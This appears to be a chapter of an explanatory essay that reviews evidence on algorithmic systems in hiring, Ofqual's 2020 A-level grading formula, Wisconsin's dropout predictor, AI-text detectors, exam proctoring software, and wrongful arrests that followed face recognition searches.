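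So these recruiters did not copy the software's tilt towards men, and they reduced it most at the stage where they looked hardest at each candidate. But they chose which vacancies to use the list for, often based on how difficult the job was, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the vacancies and not the software. The ratios also compare women with men across the whole database, regardless of occupation, but the tilt remains within occupations, as the final lists favoured men in about 85% of job categories.

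The online experiment is better evidence of cause, and the Danish study is better evidence of what professionals do. Together, they suggest that a human check works when recruiters have the time and freedom to search beyond the list, but works much less well when their job is to approve a short list.

### The case for the tools

Recruiters reading résumés without help are a weak standard of comparison for software, because they are often biased and rushed. The callback experiments measured their bias directly, and a review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries found that racial and ethnic discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time. Another study found that people hiring software engineers spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé.

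Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used a large American company's records to compare its résumé screeners with two algorithms for consulting, finance and data science jobs. The ordinary algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm also favored applicants whose chances were more uncertain. For example, two applicants might each have a predicted 20% chance, but the plausible range might be 18% to 22% for one and 5% to 35% for the other, because the company has interviewed hundreds of people like the first and hardly anyone like the second. The ordinary algorithm would rate them equally. The exploring algorithm would choose the second applicant, because the top of that range is higher, and then learn from the interview.

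| | Share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants | Share of those interviewed who are hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The ordinary algorithm would have chosen people who were far more likely to be hired, but it would have cut Black and Hispanic applicants' interviews by more than half, the danger that the Amazon case illustrates. The exploring version had a slightly smaller gain in hires but more than doubled those applicants' share. Both selected more women than the human screeners did. The human screeners' choices had almost no relation to who was hired.

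These estimates come from past data rather than a live trial. The company never interviewed many of the applicants that the algorithms preferred, so Li and colleagues inferred their chances of being hired from similar people who did get interviews. They checked this using the company's random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient screeners, much as researchers on bail compared strict and lenient judges. The strict screeners' picks did no better, which suggests that the humans were not spotting talent the data had missed. A harder problem is that whether someone is hired is itself the company's judgement. Performance ratings and promotions gave similar results, but only for a small group of employees.

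The strongest evidence in favour of AI in hiring comes from a randomised trial, although its software did not screen applicants. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the trial randomised 67,056 applicants, of whom 53,660 were assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer.

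Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received offers, against 8.70% of those interviewed by a human. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there a month later. The company's recruiters had predicted the opposite. The AI interviews covered slightly more of the required topics, and the recruiters gave those applicants higher scores. After an AI interview, 3.30% of applicants reported discrimination based on their sex, compared with 5.98% after a human one. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI, though the applicants who chose it had lower test scores on average.

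About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, technical faults affected 7%, and applicants found the conversation less natural. Recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one of their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company. The main limitation is that results for call-centre jobs, measured over one month, may not carry over to jobs where a worker's quality takes years to show.

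*Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed their final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés.

There is less public evidence on products that score interviews themselves. According to Wilson and colleagues, HireVue, a leading vendor, reported in 2017 that its screening tools had saved one client more than £1 million and cut its hiring time by 90%. Neither figure measures whether the client hired better people. Some of HireVue's assessments also analysed applicants' facial movements. A privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019, and in January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis, saying that the images added little after advances in language analysis.

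HireVue also commissioned an audit from ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The audit covered HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, but not those it built for particular employers. Applicants who took a custom assessment could learn very little about it from the audit.

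## Official records and tests of systems that score students

Exam authorities keep records of everyone they score, and researchers studying hiring software almost never see such records. The best example comes from England, which issued 718,276 A-level grades in summer 2020 without holding exams. Students usually take A-levels in three subjects at age 18. Grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail, and universities rely on them in admissions.

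The government cancelled the exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic and told Ofqual, the exam regulator, that grades should follow a similar pattern to earlier years. Students got their results on 13 August. The same day, Ofqual published *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, a 319-page technical report that explains the grading method and how it performed in tests.

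Ofqual's algorithm standardised grades statistically, using counts, percentages and one short formula, and involved no machine learning. Schools in England could follow every step, though only after the grades had gone out, whereas the Houston teachers who went to court could not recalculate their scores.

### How the formula set a grade

For each subject, Ofqual asked schools to judge the grade each student would most likely have got in the exam and to rank students within their class. Except in small classes, the formula used the rank but not the grade.

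For each A-level subject, the formula started with the share of the school's students who had reached each grade or better over the past three years (*c*). It then adjusted that share if this year's students had done better or worse than their predecessors in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16.

To make the adjustment, Ofqual sorted past students across the country into ten bands by their average GCSE result and counted how many in each band went on to get each A-level grade. In its example table, 36.1% of students in the top band got an A* and 78.6% got an A or better. In the fifth band, the figures were 0.5% and 6.7%. Applying this table to the school's earlier students shows how they would have done at a typical school (*p*), and applying it to this year's students gives the equivalent figure for them (*q*). The predicted share at or above each grade is then:

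*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *r* is the share of students whose GCSE results Ofqual could find, among past students or this year's, whichever is lower. If *r* is 60%, the formula makes only 60% of the adjustment.

Because only the difference between *q* and *p* counts, a school that usually beats the national average keeps its advantage. A school whose teaching has recently improved gets credit only if its past results already reflect the improvement.

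The exam boards then assigned grades down the teachers' rank order so that the share of students at each grade matched the prediction as closely as possible. Finally, they converted each student's position into a mark, with 100 marks to a grade, and set national grade boundaries so that the country's results came close to a national prediction. This last step could change the grades of students near a boundary.

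### A strong student in a class of 20

Suppose a school has entered 50 students for a subject in the past three years. None got an A*, one got an A and two failed. This year's class of 20 resembles the earlier ones, except for one student in the top GCSE band whose teachers expect her to get an A*. Ofqual has everyone's GCSE results, so *r* is 1.

Based on the national table, the school's earlier students would have had an average 1.1% chance of an A*, and this student has a 36.1% chance. She is one of 20 students, so she raises the class's predicted share of A* grades by (36.1 − 1.1)/20, or 1.75 percentage points. The same calculation gives the other entries in the second row, using invented averages for the earlier students.

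| | A* | A or better | B or better | C or better | D or better | E or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School's past results (*c*) | 0% | 2% | 24% | 60% | 84% | 96% |
| Adjustment (*q* − *p*) | +1.75 | +3.5 | +3.4 | +2.0 | +0.75 | +0.2 |
| Prediction (*P*) | 1.75% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 62% | 84.75% | 96.2% |
| Students out of 20 | 0.35 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 12.4 | 17.0 | 19.2 |
| Students after rounding | 0 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 17 | 19 |

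The student gets an A. For the class to receive one A*, the predicted share of A*s would have to reach 2.5%, which is half a student in 20. Even perfect GCSEs could not raise it that far, because the formula treats everyone in the top band alike. She has 580 on Ofqual's mark scale, and an A* starts at 600 before any national adjustment. If the school's one earlier A, earned by a student who left up to three years ago, had been an A*, the predicted share would have been 3.75% and she would have received an A* too.

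The school's record includes two fails, so the formula predicts 0.8 of a fail this year and rounds it to one. The lowest-ranked student gets a U, even if the teachers expected everyone to pass.

Small classes got different treatment, because no formula can predict the results of three people reliably. Ofqual measured class size with an average of this year's entry and the total past entry, calculated so that the smaller number counts more:

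size = 1 / (0.5/*this year's entry* + 0.5/*past entry*)

The class of 20 has a calculated size of 28.6. If the size was above 15, only the formula counted, and if it was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. In between, the weight on the teachers' grades fell steadily as the size rose. A class of 6 with 18 past students has a size of 9, so its teachers' grades would count for 60%. If the same strong student had been in a class of 3 at a school with 9 past entries, the size would have been 4.5 and she would have received her A*.

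### How accurate it was in tests

Ofqual compared 11 methods by using each to predict the 2019 grades from earlier years' data and checking the predictions against the actual results. In the four A-level subjects it tested, the chosen method's accuracy was within about two percentage points of the best. Ofqual also considered how easily four exam boards could apply the method and whether it treated different groups of students alike.

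Ofqual reported that the method predicted the exact grade for 68% of students in history, 65% in biology, 61% in mathematics, 50% in French and 27% in Italian. In mathematics, the other 39% would have meant about 33,000 wrong grades in a single year. The Italian figure is worse than what happened in 2020, because these tests also applied the formula to small classes.

Its more flattering measure was the share of predictions within one grade of the truth, though a student can lose a university place over one grade. That share was above 90% in 51 of the 55 subjects tested, excluding schools with fewer than 10 students in a subject.

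Ofqual argued that ordinary exams are imperfect too. It found that the formula's accuracy fell in a similar range to how often an examiner's marking leads to the same grade as a senior examiner's. The comparison favours the formula, because the tests assumed that teachers had ranked their students in the right order. Past studies found a correlation of 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' estimates and actual grades, which is good but leaves many students in the wrong place. The formula's real accuracy must have been lower than the tests suggested, but nobody can measure by how much, because the 2020 exams never took place.

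### Whose grades fell

Of the 718,276 A-level grades, 58.7% were the same as the teachers' grades. The formula lowered 39.1% (about 281,000 grades), with 35.6% falling by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. It raised only 2.2%. In its executive summary, Ofqual instead reported that 96.4% of grades were the same as the teachers' or within one grade, which includes the grades lowered by one.

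Results rose overall compared with 2019, but unevenly:

| Type of school or college | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Much of the private schools' gain probably came from the exception that let teachers' grades stand in small classes, since those grades were generous and private schools often teach in small groups. The pattern across subjects supports this. In music, 69% of the schools and colleges offering the subject had classes small enough for the exception, and the share of A and A* grades rose by 16.5 points. In psychology, the figures were 8% and 0.5 points.

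The table exaggerates the contrast between private schools and comprehensives, though. Private schools started from a much higher level, so their proportional rise was 11%, close to the 10% at comprehensives. The colleges did worst on both measures. Their classes tend to be large, so the formula decided nearly all their grades.

Nobody could have drawn these conclusions confidently from a sample. A random sample of 100 schools and colleges would have included only about 11 of the 308 that entered students for A-level Latin. Because Ofqual had every grade on record, it could count results for each subject and type of school without sampling error and find the few combinations where its rules worked differently. The records were just as complete before the grades went out, but Ofqual did not look at everything in them. According to Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020), the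 regulator had not considered the built-in advantage for private schools.

Ofqual had foreseen from simulations with 2019 data that the exception for small classes would inflate results most in subjects such as Latin, German and Polish. It could have offset the inflation by lowering grades in large classes, but decided against this because those students would have got lower grades only to make up for the generous treatment of small classes. Applying the formula to small classes would not have been fairer either. Channel 4's *Did England exam system favour private schools* (2020) pointed out that one or two unusual results from an earlier year could then have decided a student's grade, and that the exception also protected special schools and schools with little or no exam history.

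*A-level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* (Carr, 2020) reported that poorer students' grades fell more than richer students' when the formula replaced their teachers' grades. Ofqual said it had found no evidence of bias after testing whether the relationship between grades and students' backgrounds was the same in 2020 as in 2018 and 2019. A formula that reproduced existing inequalities would pass that test. The test was a reasonable way to check whether the new method had made things worse, but it could not show whether a bright student at a school with poor results had received a fair grade.

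### The case for standardising, and the reversal

Ofqual's main argument was that teachers' grades were too high. If the exam boards had awarded them, 37.7% of grades would have been A or A*, compared with 25.2% in 2019, and 13.9% would have been A*, compared with 7.7%. These shares normally change by about one percentage point between years. Most teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day, but in any real exam some students have a bad day.

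Its second argument was about fairness between schools. Teachers had no time to agree on a common standard, so some schools graded more generously than others, and a student with a cautious teacher would have lost out to an equally good student with an optimistic one. Exam boards check teachers' marking of coursework in normal years for the same reason. I find this the stronger argument, because high grades for everyone mostly create a problem for universities, while uneven generosity harms particular students.

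The public did not accept either argument. Students could see that their teachers had expected a better grade and that a calculation about their school had lowered it. On 17 August, four days after the results, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021) reports that the boards reissued the results using teachers' grades wherever these were higher. Two-thirds of students had at least one A-level grade raised, according to TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021).

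Private schools kept their lead after the reversal. Schools Week reported that 60.9% of their final grades were A or A*, up 16.6 points on 2019, still the largest rise of any type of school. This fits Ofqual's warning about teachers' grades, though complete records can show only that the gap grew, not whether private schools' teachers were more generous. A later evaluation for Ofqual found that teachers' grades at GCSE and A-level were on average about half a grade higher than results in earlier years, and that most relationships between grades and students' characteristics had stayed stable.

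Ofqual's technical report helped critics find the effect of small classes within a day, but by then universities were already acting on the grades. If Ofqual had published the rules and its 2019 simulations in July, outsiders could have applied them to past results for each type of school and found the problem in time to change the formula.

### Wisconsin's dropout predictor

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ran from 2012 to 2023 and used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including race and family income, to predict who would graduate on time. The state's education department said the system's predictions could lead to interventions that kept pupils in school. But it gave schools no instructions on how to act on a score and did not systematically record what they did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

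Perdomo and colleagues used nearly a decade of state records to test whether the system helped. They compared pupils whose scores were just on either side of the line between two risk labels, because high-risk pupils as a whole were always more likely to drop out than low-risk pupils. The pupils near the line were almost identical except for their labels. If the higher-risk label led teachers to help, more of the pupils who received it should have graduated.

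They found no evidence that the system had raised graduation rates. The estimates were compatible with a gain of a few percentage points, but also with no gain. The method needs many pupils close to the line between labels, so the study used a whole state's records over several years. The method measures the effect of changing a pupil's label, so it would miss any benefit that schools got simply from having the scores.

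The predictions were accurate. The researchers found that most of the useful information was about the school, and that giving every pupil in a school the same predicted chance of graduating would have been nearly as accurate as the individual scores. If that is right, Wisconsin could have sent extra money to the schools with the lowest graduation rates without labelling each child's risk.

The Markup obtained the department's internal 2021 analysis of false alarms, meaning pupils who graduated on time although the system had predicted they would not. The false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils. The Markup described the rate as the share of flagged pupils who graduated. A gap that large in this share is hard to reconcile with Perdomo and colleagues' finding that the scores were also accurate for pupils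 from marginalised groups. It would be less surprising if the department had divided the false alarms by all pupils who graduated, because different graduation rates alone can produce a large gap on that measure. ProPublica used the equivalent measure for COMPAS. Under either definition, Black pupils who were going to graduate were more likely than white pupils to have a red label that their teachers could see.

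Early warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure when schools have a plan for using them. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites an experiment by Faria and colleagues (2017) that randomly assigned 73 American high schools to adopt an early warning programme or carry on as usual. After a year, 10% of pupils in the programme's schools were chronically absent, compared with 14% in the other schools, and 21% had failed a course, compared with 26%. Besides flagging pupils, the programme set out steps for staff teams to choose help for each one and check whether it worked.

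### Detectors of AI-written text

Ofqual and Wisconsin could compare their predictions with real exam results or graduations. Universities rarely have a record of whether a student or an AI wrote an essay, so the evidence on the accuracy of AI-text detectors comes from laboratory tests.

Many early AI-text detectors measured how easily a language model could predict each next word, and treated easily predicted text as a sign of AI. Text with common words and simple sentences is easy to predict, and people writing in a second language tend to write this way.

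In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written. About a fifth of the essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 98% by at least one. The same detectors made few mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds.

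The researchers then tested whether vocabulary caused the false positives. They asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the false positive rate fell to about 12%. The detectors were therefore less likely to flag essays edited by AI than the originals, which students had written themselves. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the words in the American essays, the rate rose from about 5% to 57%.

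Those results are for detectors from early 2023 and are a poor guide to current products. Jiang, Hao and colleagues trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024). They reported nearly perfect accuracy and no bias against non-native speakers. This shows that detectors can avoid the bias if their training essays include enough non-native writing, though commercial detectors may not do so.

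Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors of AI-generated text and an open-source one. The best, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero, and it stayed accurate on very short passages and on text that other software had altered to look human. The open-source detector did much worse. The passages included reviews, news articles and résumés, so the test is weaker evidence of how detectors perform on student essays, especially those by non-native speakers. A university therefore needs to know which detector it has bought and to test it on its own students' writing.

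Even a good detector produces many false accusations if a university runs it on everything. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023, noting that it had submitted 75,000 papers the year before and that Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1% would have meant around 750 wrongly flagged papers. The proportion of accused students who are innocent also depends on what share of essays are AI-written. If a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others, one accused student in eleven is innocent when 10% of essays are AI-written, and more than a third are innocent when only 2% of essays are AI-written.

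Australian Catholic University is a documented case of large-scale false accusations. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university said these figures were substantially overstated, but confirmed that it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation, which would be about 1,500 cases on the ABC's figures. Staff had asked students for their notes and internet search histories to prove their innocence, and some students waited months for a decision.

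The university said it had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's AI report was the only evidence, and it dropped the tool in March 2025. The dismissed cases cannot be used to calculate the detector's false positive rate, because some referrals did not come from the detector and some students whose cases went ahead may have been innocent. The episode shows that a detector's report could start an investigation before anyone had other evidence.

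People who often use ChatGPT for writing may be a useful check. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), the majority verdict of five such people was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Lecturers usually read the reports, and those who rarely use these tools may do much worse.

### Exam monitoring

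Remote proctoring software has a similar problem, because its flags for suspicious behaviour only mark recordings for someone to review. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) examined the flags that one program gave 357 students at an American university. The program was significantly more likely to flag Black students and students with darker skin for instructor review. Flag rates did not differ between men and women overall, but the program flagged women with the darkest skin far more often than darker-skinned men or lighter-skinned students of either sex. As in *Gender Shades*, separate figures for sex and skin tone would have hidden the worst-affected group.

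The researchers could not know for certain who had cheated, but real differences in cheating are unlikely to explain the results, since they would have to be concentrated among darker-skinned women. More likely, the software had more trouble finding and following darker faces on a webcam. A sample of 357 from one university cannot show whether other products have the same fault, or whether later versions have fixed it.

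*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes a small experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands in which the researchers knew who had cheated, because they had asked six of the 30 students to do so. The software flagged none of the six, and a person who checked the recordings caught one. With so few cheaters, the true detection rate could still be well above zero, but the result gives a university little reason to assume that an unflagged exam was honest. Better estimates would need the outcomes of reviews from many universities, matched to the software's flags and broken down by group.

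## Records of wrongful arrests after face recognition searches

Laboratory tests of face recognition do not measure how police officers act on the results. The public knows about this mostly from searches that led to wrongful arrests. In the United States, an officer seeking an arrest warrant must show a judge probable cause, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed the crime. Many police departments tell officers that a face recognition match is not enough to establish probable cause. Under this lead-only rule, officers may investigate someone because of a match, but they need other evidence before making an arrest.

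### From a restaurant video to a warrant

The most detailed account of such an arrest is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which lawyers for Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, filed in July in a suit they began in June. It presents only Dillon's side, and no court has tested its claims. But much of it quotes or describes police documents, and the lawyers say which points they are inferring.

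Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next morning an officer took two photos with his phone, apparently of a computer screen showing the security video. The man's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned at an angle.

Scott O'Connell, the investigating officer, spoke to the restaurant manager, who had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said. She told O'Connell the man was a regular customer. O'Connell found no suspect in booking photos or the county's sex offender register, so he sent pictures to neighbouring forces. Dillon's lawyers believe O'Connell sent the phone photos, although he had the video.

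A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied on 15 December, and O'Connell's notes recorded "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The figure was a similarity score, not a probability. The lawyers believe the sergeant did not tell O'Connell how many other people the software had returned or how they had scored. If the next candidate had scored 92%, the figure would have been almost useless for choosing between them.

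O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. By Dillon's account, he told the officer that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose, and O'Connell answered that he was convinced it was Dillon. O'Connell did not record the call in the case file.

On 10 January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photos, first one at a time and then all together. She wrote that she was 100% sure the man was number two, who was Dillon. Nobody showed the photos to the girl. Two days later an analyst checked the county's licence plate cameras for Dillon's two vehicles on the day of the incident and the days before and after, and found neither. He could have come in another car, so this was weak evidence of innocence, but it was the only check police made that did not depend on his face.

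O'Connell applied for a warrant on 31 July, after six months with no entries in the file, and a judge signed it the next day. He told the judge about the 93% match and the manager's choice. He left out the poor quality of the photos, the licence plate search, Dillon's denial and scar, and his own department's rule that a match is only a lead. He also did not mention that the suspect was a regular customer and that Dillon lived 300 miles away, which together made it unlikely that Dillon was the suspect.

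A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. He spent the night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest (his lawyers miscounted this as 69).

In the original *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), Dillon's lawyers wrote that the match came from FACES, a search system that Florida's police forces share. They did not identify the program in the amended version, and the sheriff who runs FACES is no longer a defendant. Nearly two years after the arrest, the lawyers apparently could not be sure which software had produced the match.

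### Why the line-up was not a second piece of evidence

Police normally put someone in a line-up because of a tip, a fingerprint or a connection to the victim. If that person is innocent, there is no particular reason for them to look more like the culprit than the others in the line-up do. A face recognition search removes this protection, because the software selects the suspect for looking like the culprit. Officers then add photos of people who resemble the suspect, and these people will probably look less like the culprit. An honest witness with an imperfect memory will therefore tend to choose the suspect, even if the suspect is innocent.

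In a hypothetical case, suppose there is a 50% chance before the line-up that the suspect is guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked raises the chance that the suspect is guilty to 86%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 50% of the time, being picked raises it to only 55%.

Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told reporters for The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) that many people may be unable to tell a lookalike from the culprit. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said. The manager in Jacksonville Beach said she had seen the man several times, which should have made her a better witness than most, but she still chose someone who says he had never been there.

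An officer who compares the two photos by eye can also be misled by a lookalike. Independent evidence has to distinguish the culprit from a lookalike, as fingerprints, phone location or payment records can. Dillon's lawyers believe the man in the restaurant had ordered online or through an app, which would probably have left a phone number, an email address or payment details. They also believe police never asked for this information.

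### Detroit and Fargo

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over the theft of watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan, had picked him from hundreds of photos that face recognition software returned. In a 2023 deposition, she explained that the growth pattern of his facial hair and the thickness of his lips had matched. Police also used a photo line-up.

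In a settlement announced in June 2024, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that officers must collect independent evidence before seeking a warrant for someone identified by the software. According to Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, officers can no longer ask for a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. This requirement is much stricter than the ordinary rule that a match is only a lead, and it would have blocked the warrant for Dillon. Indiana has passed a similar law.

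Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, was jailed for five months after a face recognition error. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected her of bank fraud committed there in April and May 2025, although she says she had never visited the state. The search used Clearview AI and a photo from a fake identity card, according to IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error*. A nearby police department had run the search, and Fargo's police chief learned this only in March 2026, Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News. Bank records showed that Lipps was in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the fraud.

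Reports of her time in jail range from five months to six. US Marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025, and she left the jail in North Dakota on 24 December, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, so she was held for 163 days, or five months and ten days. Tampa Free Press' *Face of a Stranger* reports that she spent 108 of those days in a Tennessee jail without bail, waiting for extradition. The Fargo detective did not know until 5 December that she was in North Dakota.

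Dillon spent one night in jail and Lipps spent 163 days, so the harm from a false match depends heavily on what courts and jails do next. Lipps's lawyers told CNN, in a report carried by television station KEYT, that they had seen an email notifying North Dakota officials of her arrest the day it happened. Fargo police said they could not determine who had been notified.

Fargo's police at first defended their safeguards. In March the chief admitted mistakes and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). Prosecutors had dismissed the charges in a way that lets them charge her again. In September she sued the city and the detective for $10 million.

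### How common arrests without other evidence are

The Washington Post's reporters identified 75 American police departments that use face recognition and obtained records of arrests from 40. The records from 17 departments had too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had arrested people identified by the software despite having no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. These 15 departments were in 12 states, and most had policies against such arrests. One police report called an unconfirmed result a "100% match".

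The finding means that 65% of departments with usable records had made an unsupported arrest at least once, not that 65% of arrests were unsupported. The departments were not a random sample, and the count would miss cases where officers left the software out of their reports. Not all of the people arrested were innocent. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested four people this way. One pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending when the Post published its findings.

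The Post also identified eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition search. According to Lazzaro's *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (2025), police did not check alibis in six of the cases or collect key evidence in five. They ignored the suspect's physical features in three cases and evidence that contradicted the match in two.

Detectives in St Louis ran a face recognition search for a man whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask, then showed the victim a line-up that included Christopher Gatlin. The victim had told them that a brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. He leaned towards another man until a detective encouraged him to imagine both men wearing a hat, and then he chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge excluded the identification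 after watching the officers' video of it, and prosecutors dropped the case.

### What the counts leave out

The latest count, in the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026), is 15 people as of June 2026. This is a minimum, and it depends on how a case is defined. The Post's eight include Jason Vernau, whom Miami police held for three days after the software correctly identified him in a bank's video. He was a customer cashing a genuine cheque, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. The ACLU's named cases include neither him nor Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit against a Kentucky detective reached a ruling in November 2026. Counting both would bring the total to 17.

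Cases can also take years to become public. These are some of the dates in the Dillon complaint and the evidence that police had besides the match:

| Person | Arrest | First public report | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | February 2019 | December 2020 | An officer's visual comparison |
| Robert Williams, Detroit | January 2020 | June 2020 | Photo line-up |
| Kimberlee Williams, on a Maryland warrant | June 2021 | April 2026 | Detectives' visual comparison |
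| Christopher Gatlin, St Louis | August 2021 | January 2025 | Photo line-up |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | February 2023 | August 2023 | Photo line-up |

Cases have taken up to five years to become public, so nobody can tell from the list whether wrongful arrests are becoming more or less common. It is also too early to judge Detroit's new rule. All three of the city's known cases happened before the settlement, but a later one might not be public yet.

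The count also cannot give an error rate, because the total number of arrests made after face recognition searches is unknown. Florida's FACES system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month for at least 196 agencies, according to Dillon's original complaint, and no public record shows how many lead to an arrest. If 2% did, that would be about 1,900 arrests a year. If one in 1,000 of those were wrongful, Florida would have about two wrongful arrests a year. At one in 100, it would have about 19. The ACLU's list has three people arrested in Florida or on a Florida warrant, which is compatible with either rate if most cases never come to light.

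Many wrongful arrests that follow face recognition searches probably never become public. Most American police departments do not have to report that they use face recognition, and few keep records of it. The Washington Post found that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose a search, and that complaints often said only that a suspect "has been identified". A New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure in *State v. Arteaga*, but a defendant has to know about a search to ask for its details.

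Some face recognition searches are hard even for the police to trace. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail because a bank investigator sent a suspect's picture to an email list, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with her name. The ACLU has not said who ran the search. Two of the three Maryland police forces that sought her arrest learned only that somebody had "recognized" the suspect.

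The people on the list are also unusual because they could show their innocence. Lipps had bank records, and Kimberlee Williams had social media posts tagged to Oklahoma. Gatlin thinks he was at home with his family, but police first approached him eight months after the attack, and he had no proof. An innocent person in his position with a less persistent lawyer might have pleaded guilty, and the search would then appear in the official record as a success.

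### Whether the officers or the software failed

Police and the industry answer that the software only produces leads, and that officers are to blame when they treat a lead as proof. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* argues that police, not the software, usually make the mistake. The sheriff of Jacksonville said he would probably throw out any officer who offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, said that Jacksonville Beach police had been wrong to arrest Dillon on that basis.

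There is good evidence for this view. In Vernau's case the software made no mistake, and checking the time of his transaction would have cleared him. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators combined face recognition with phone location data and social media posts, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. In Reno, Nevada, an officer who had arrested an innocent man, Jason Killinger, took full responsibility. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer testified that the arrest needed corroboration and had none.

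In the Dillon case, a sergeant in the Jacksonville sheriff's office passed on the misleading "93% match" to the officers. The same office later had Jalil Richardson extradited from North Carolina over a car theft after another wrong face recognition result. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

Careful review by trained people is also a weaker safeguard than the industry argues. Coulson was a trained examiner and chose the wrong man. Dillon's lawyers cite average error rates of about 30% for professional examiners on simulated searches. Biometric Update itself suggested that the software may be too good at finding people who resemble the suspect, which would make witnesses and officers more likely to miss its mistakes when they check the results.

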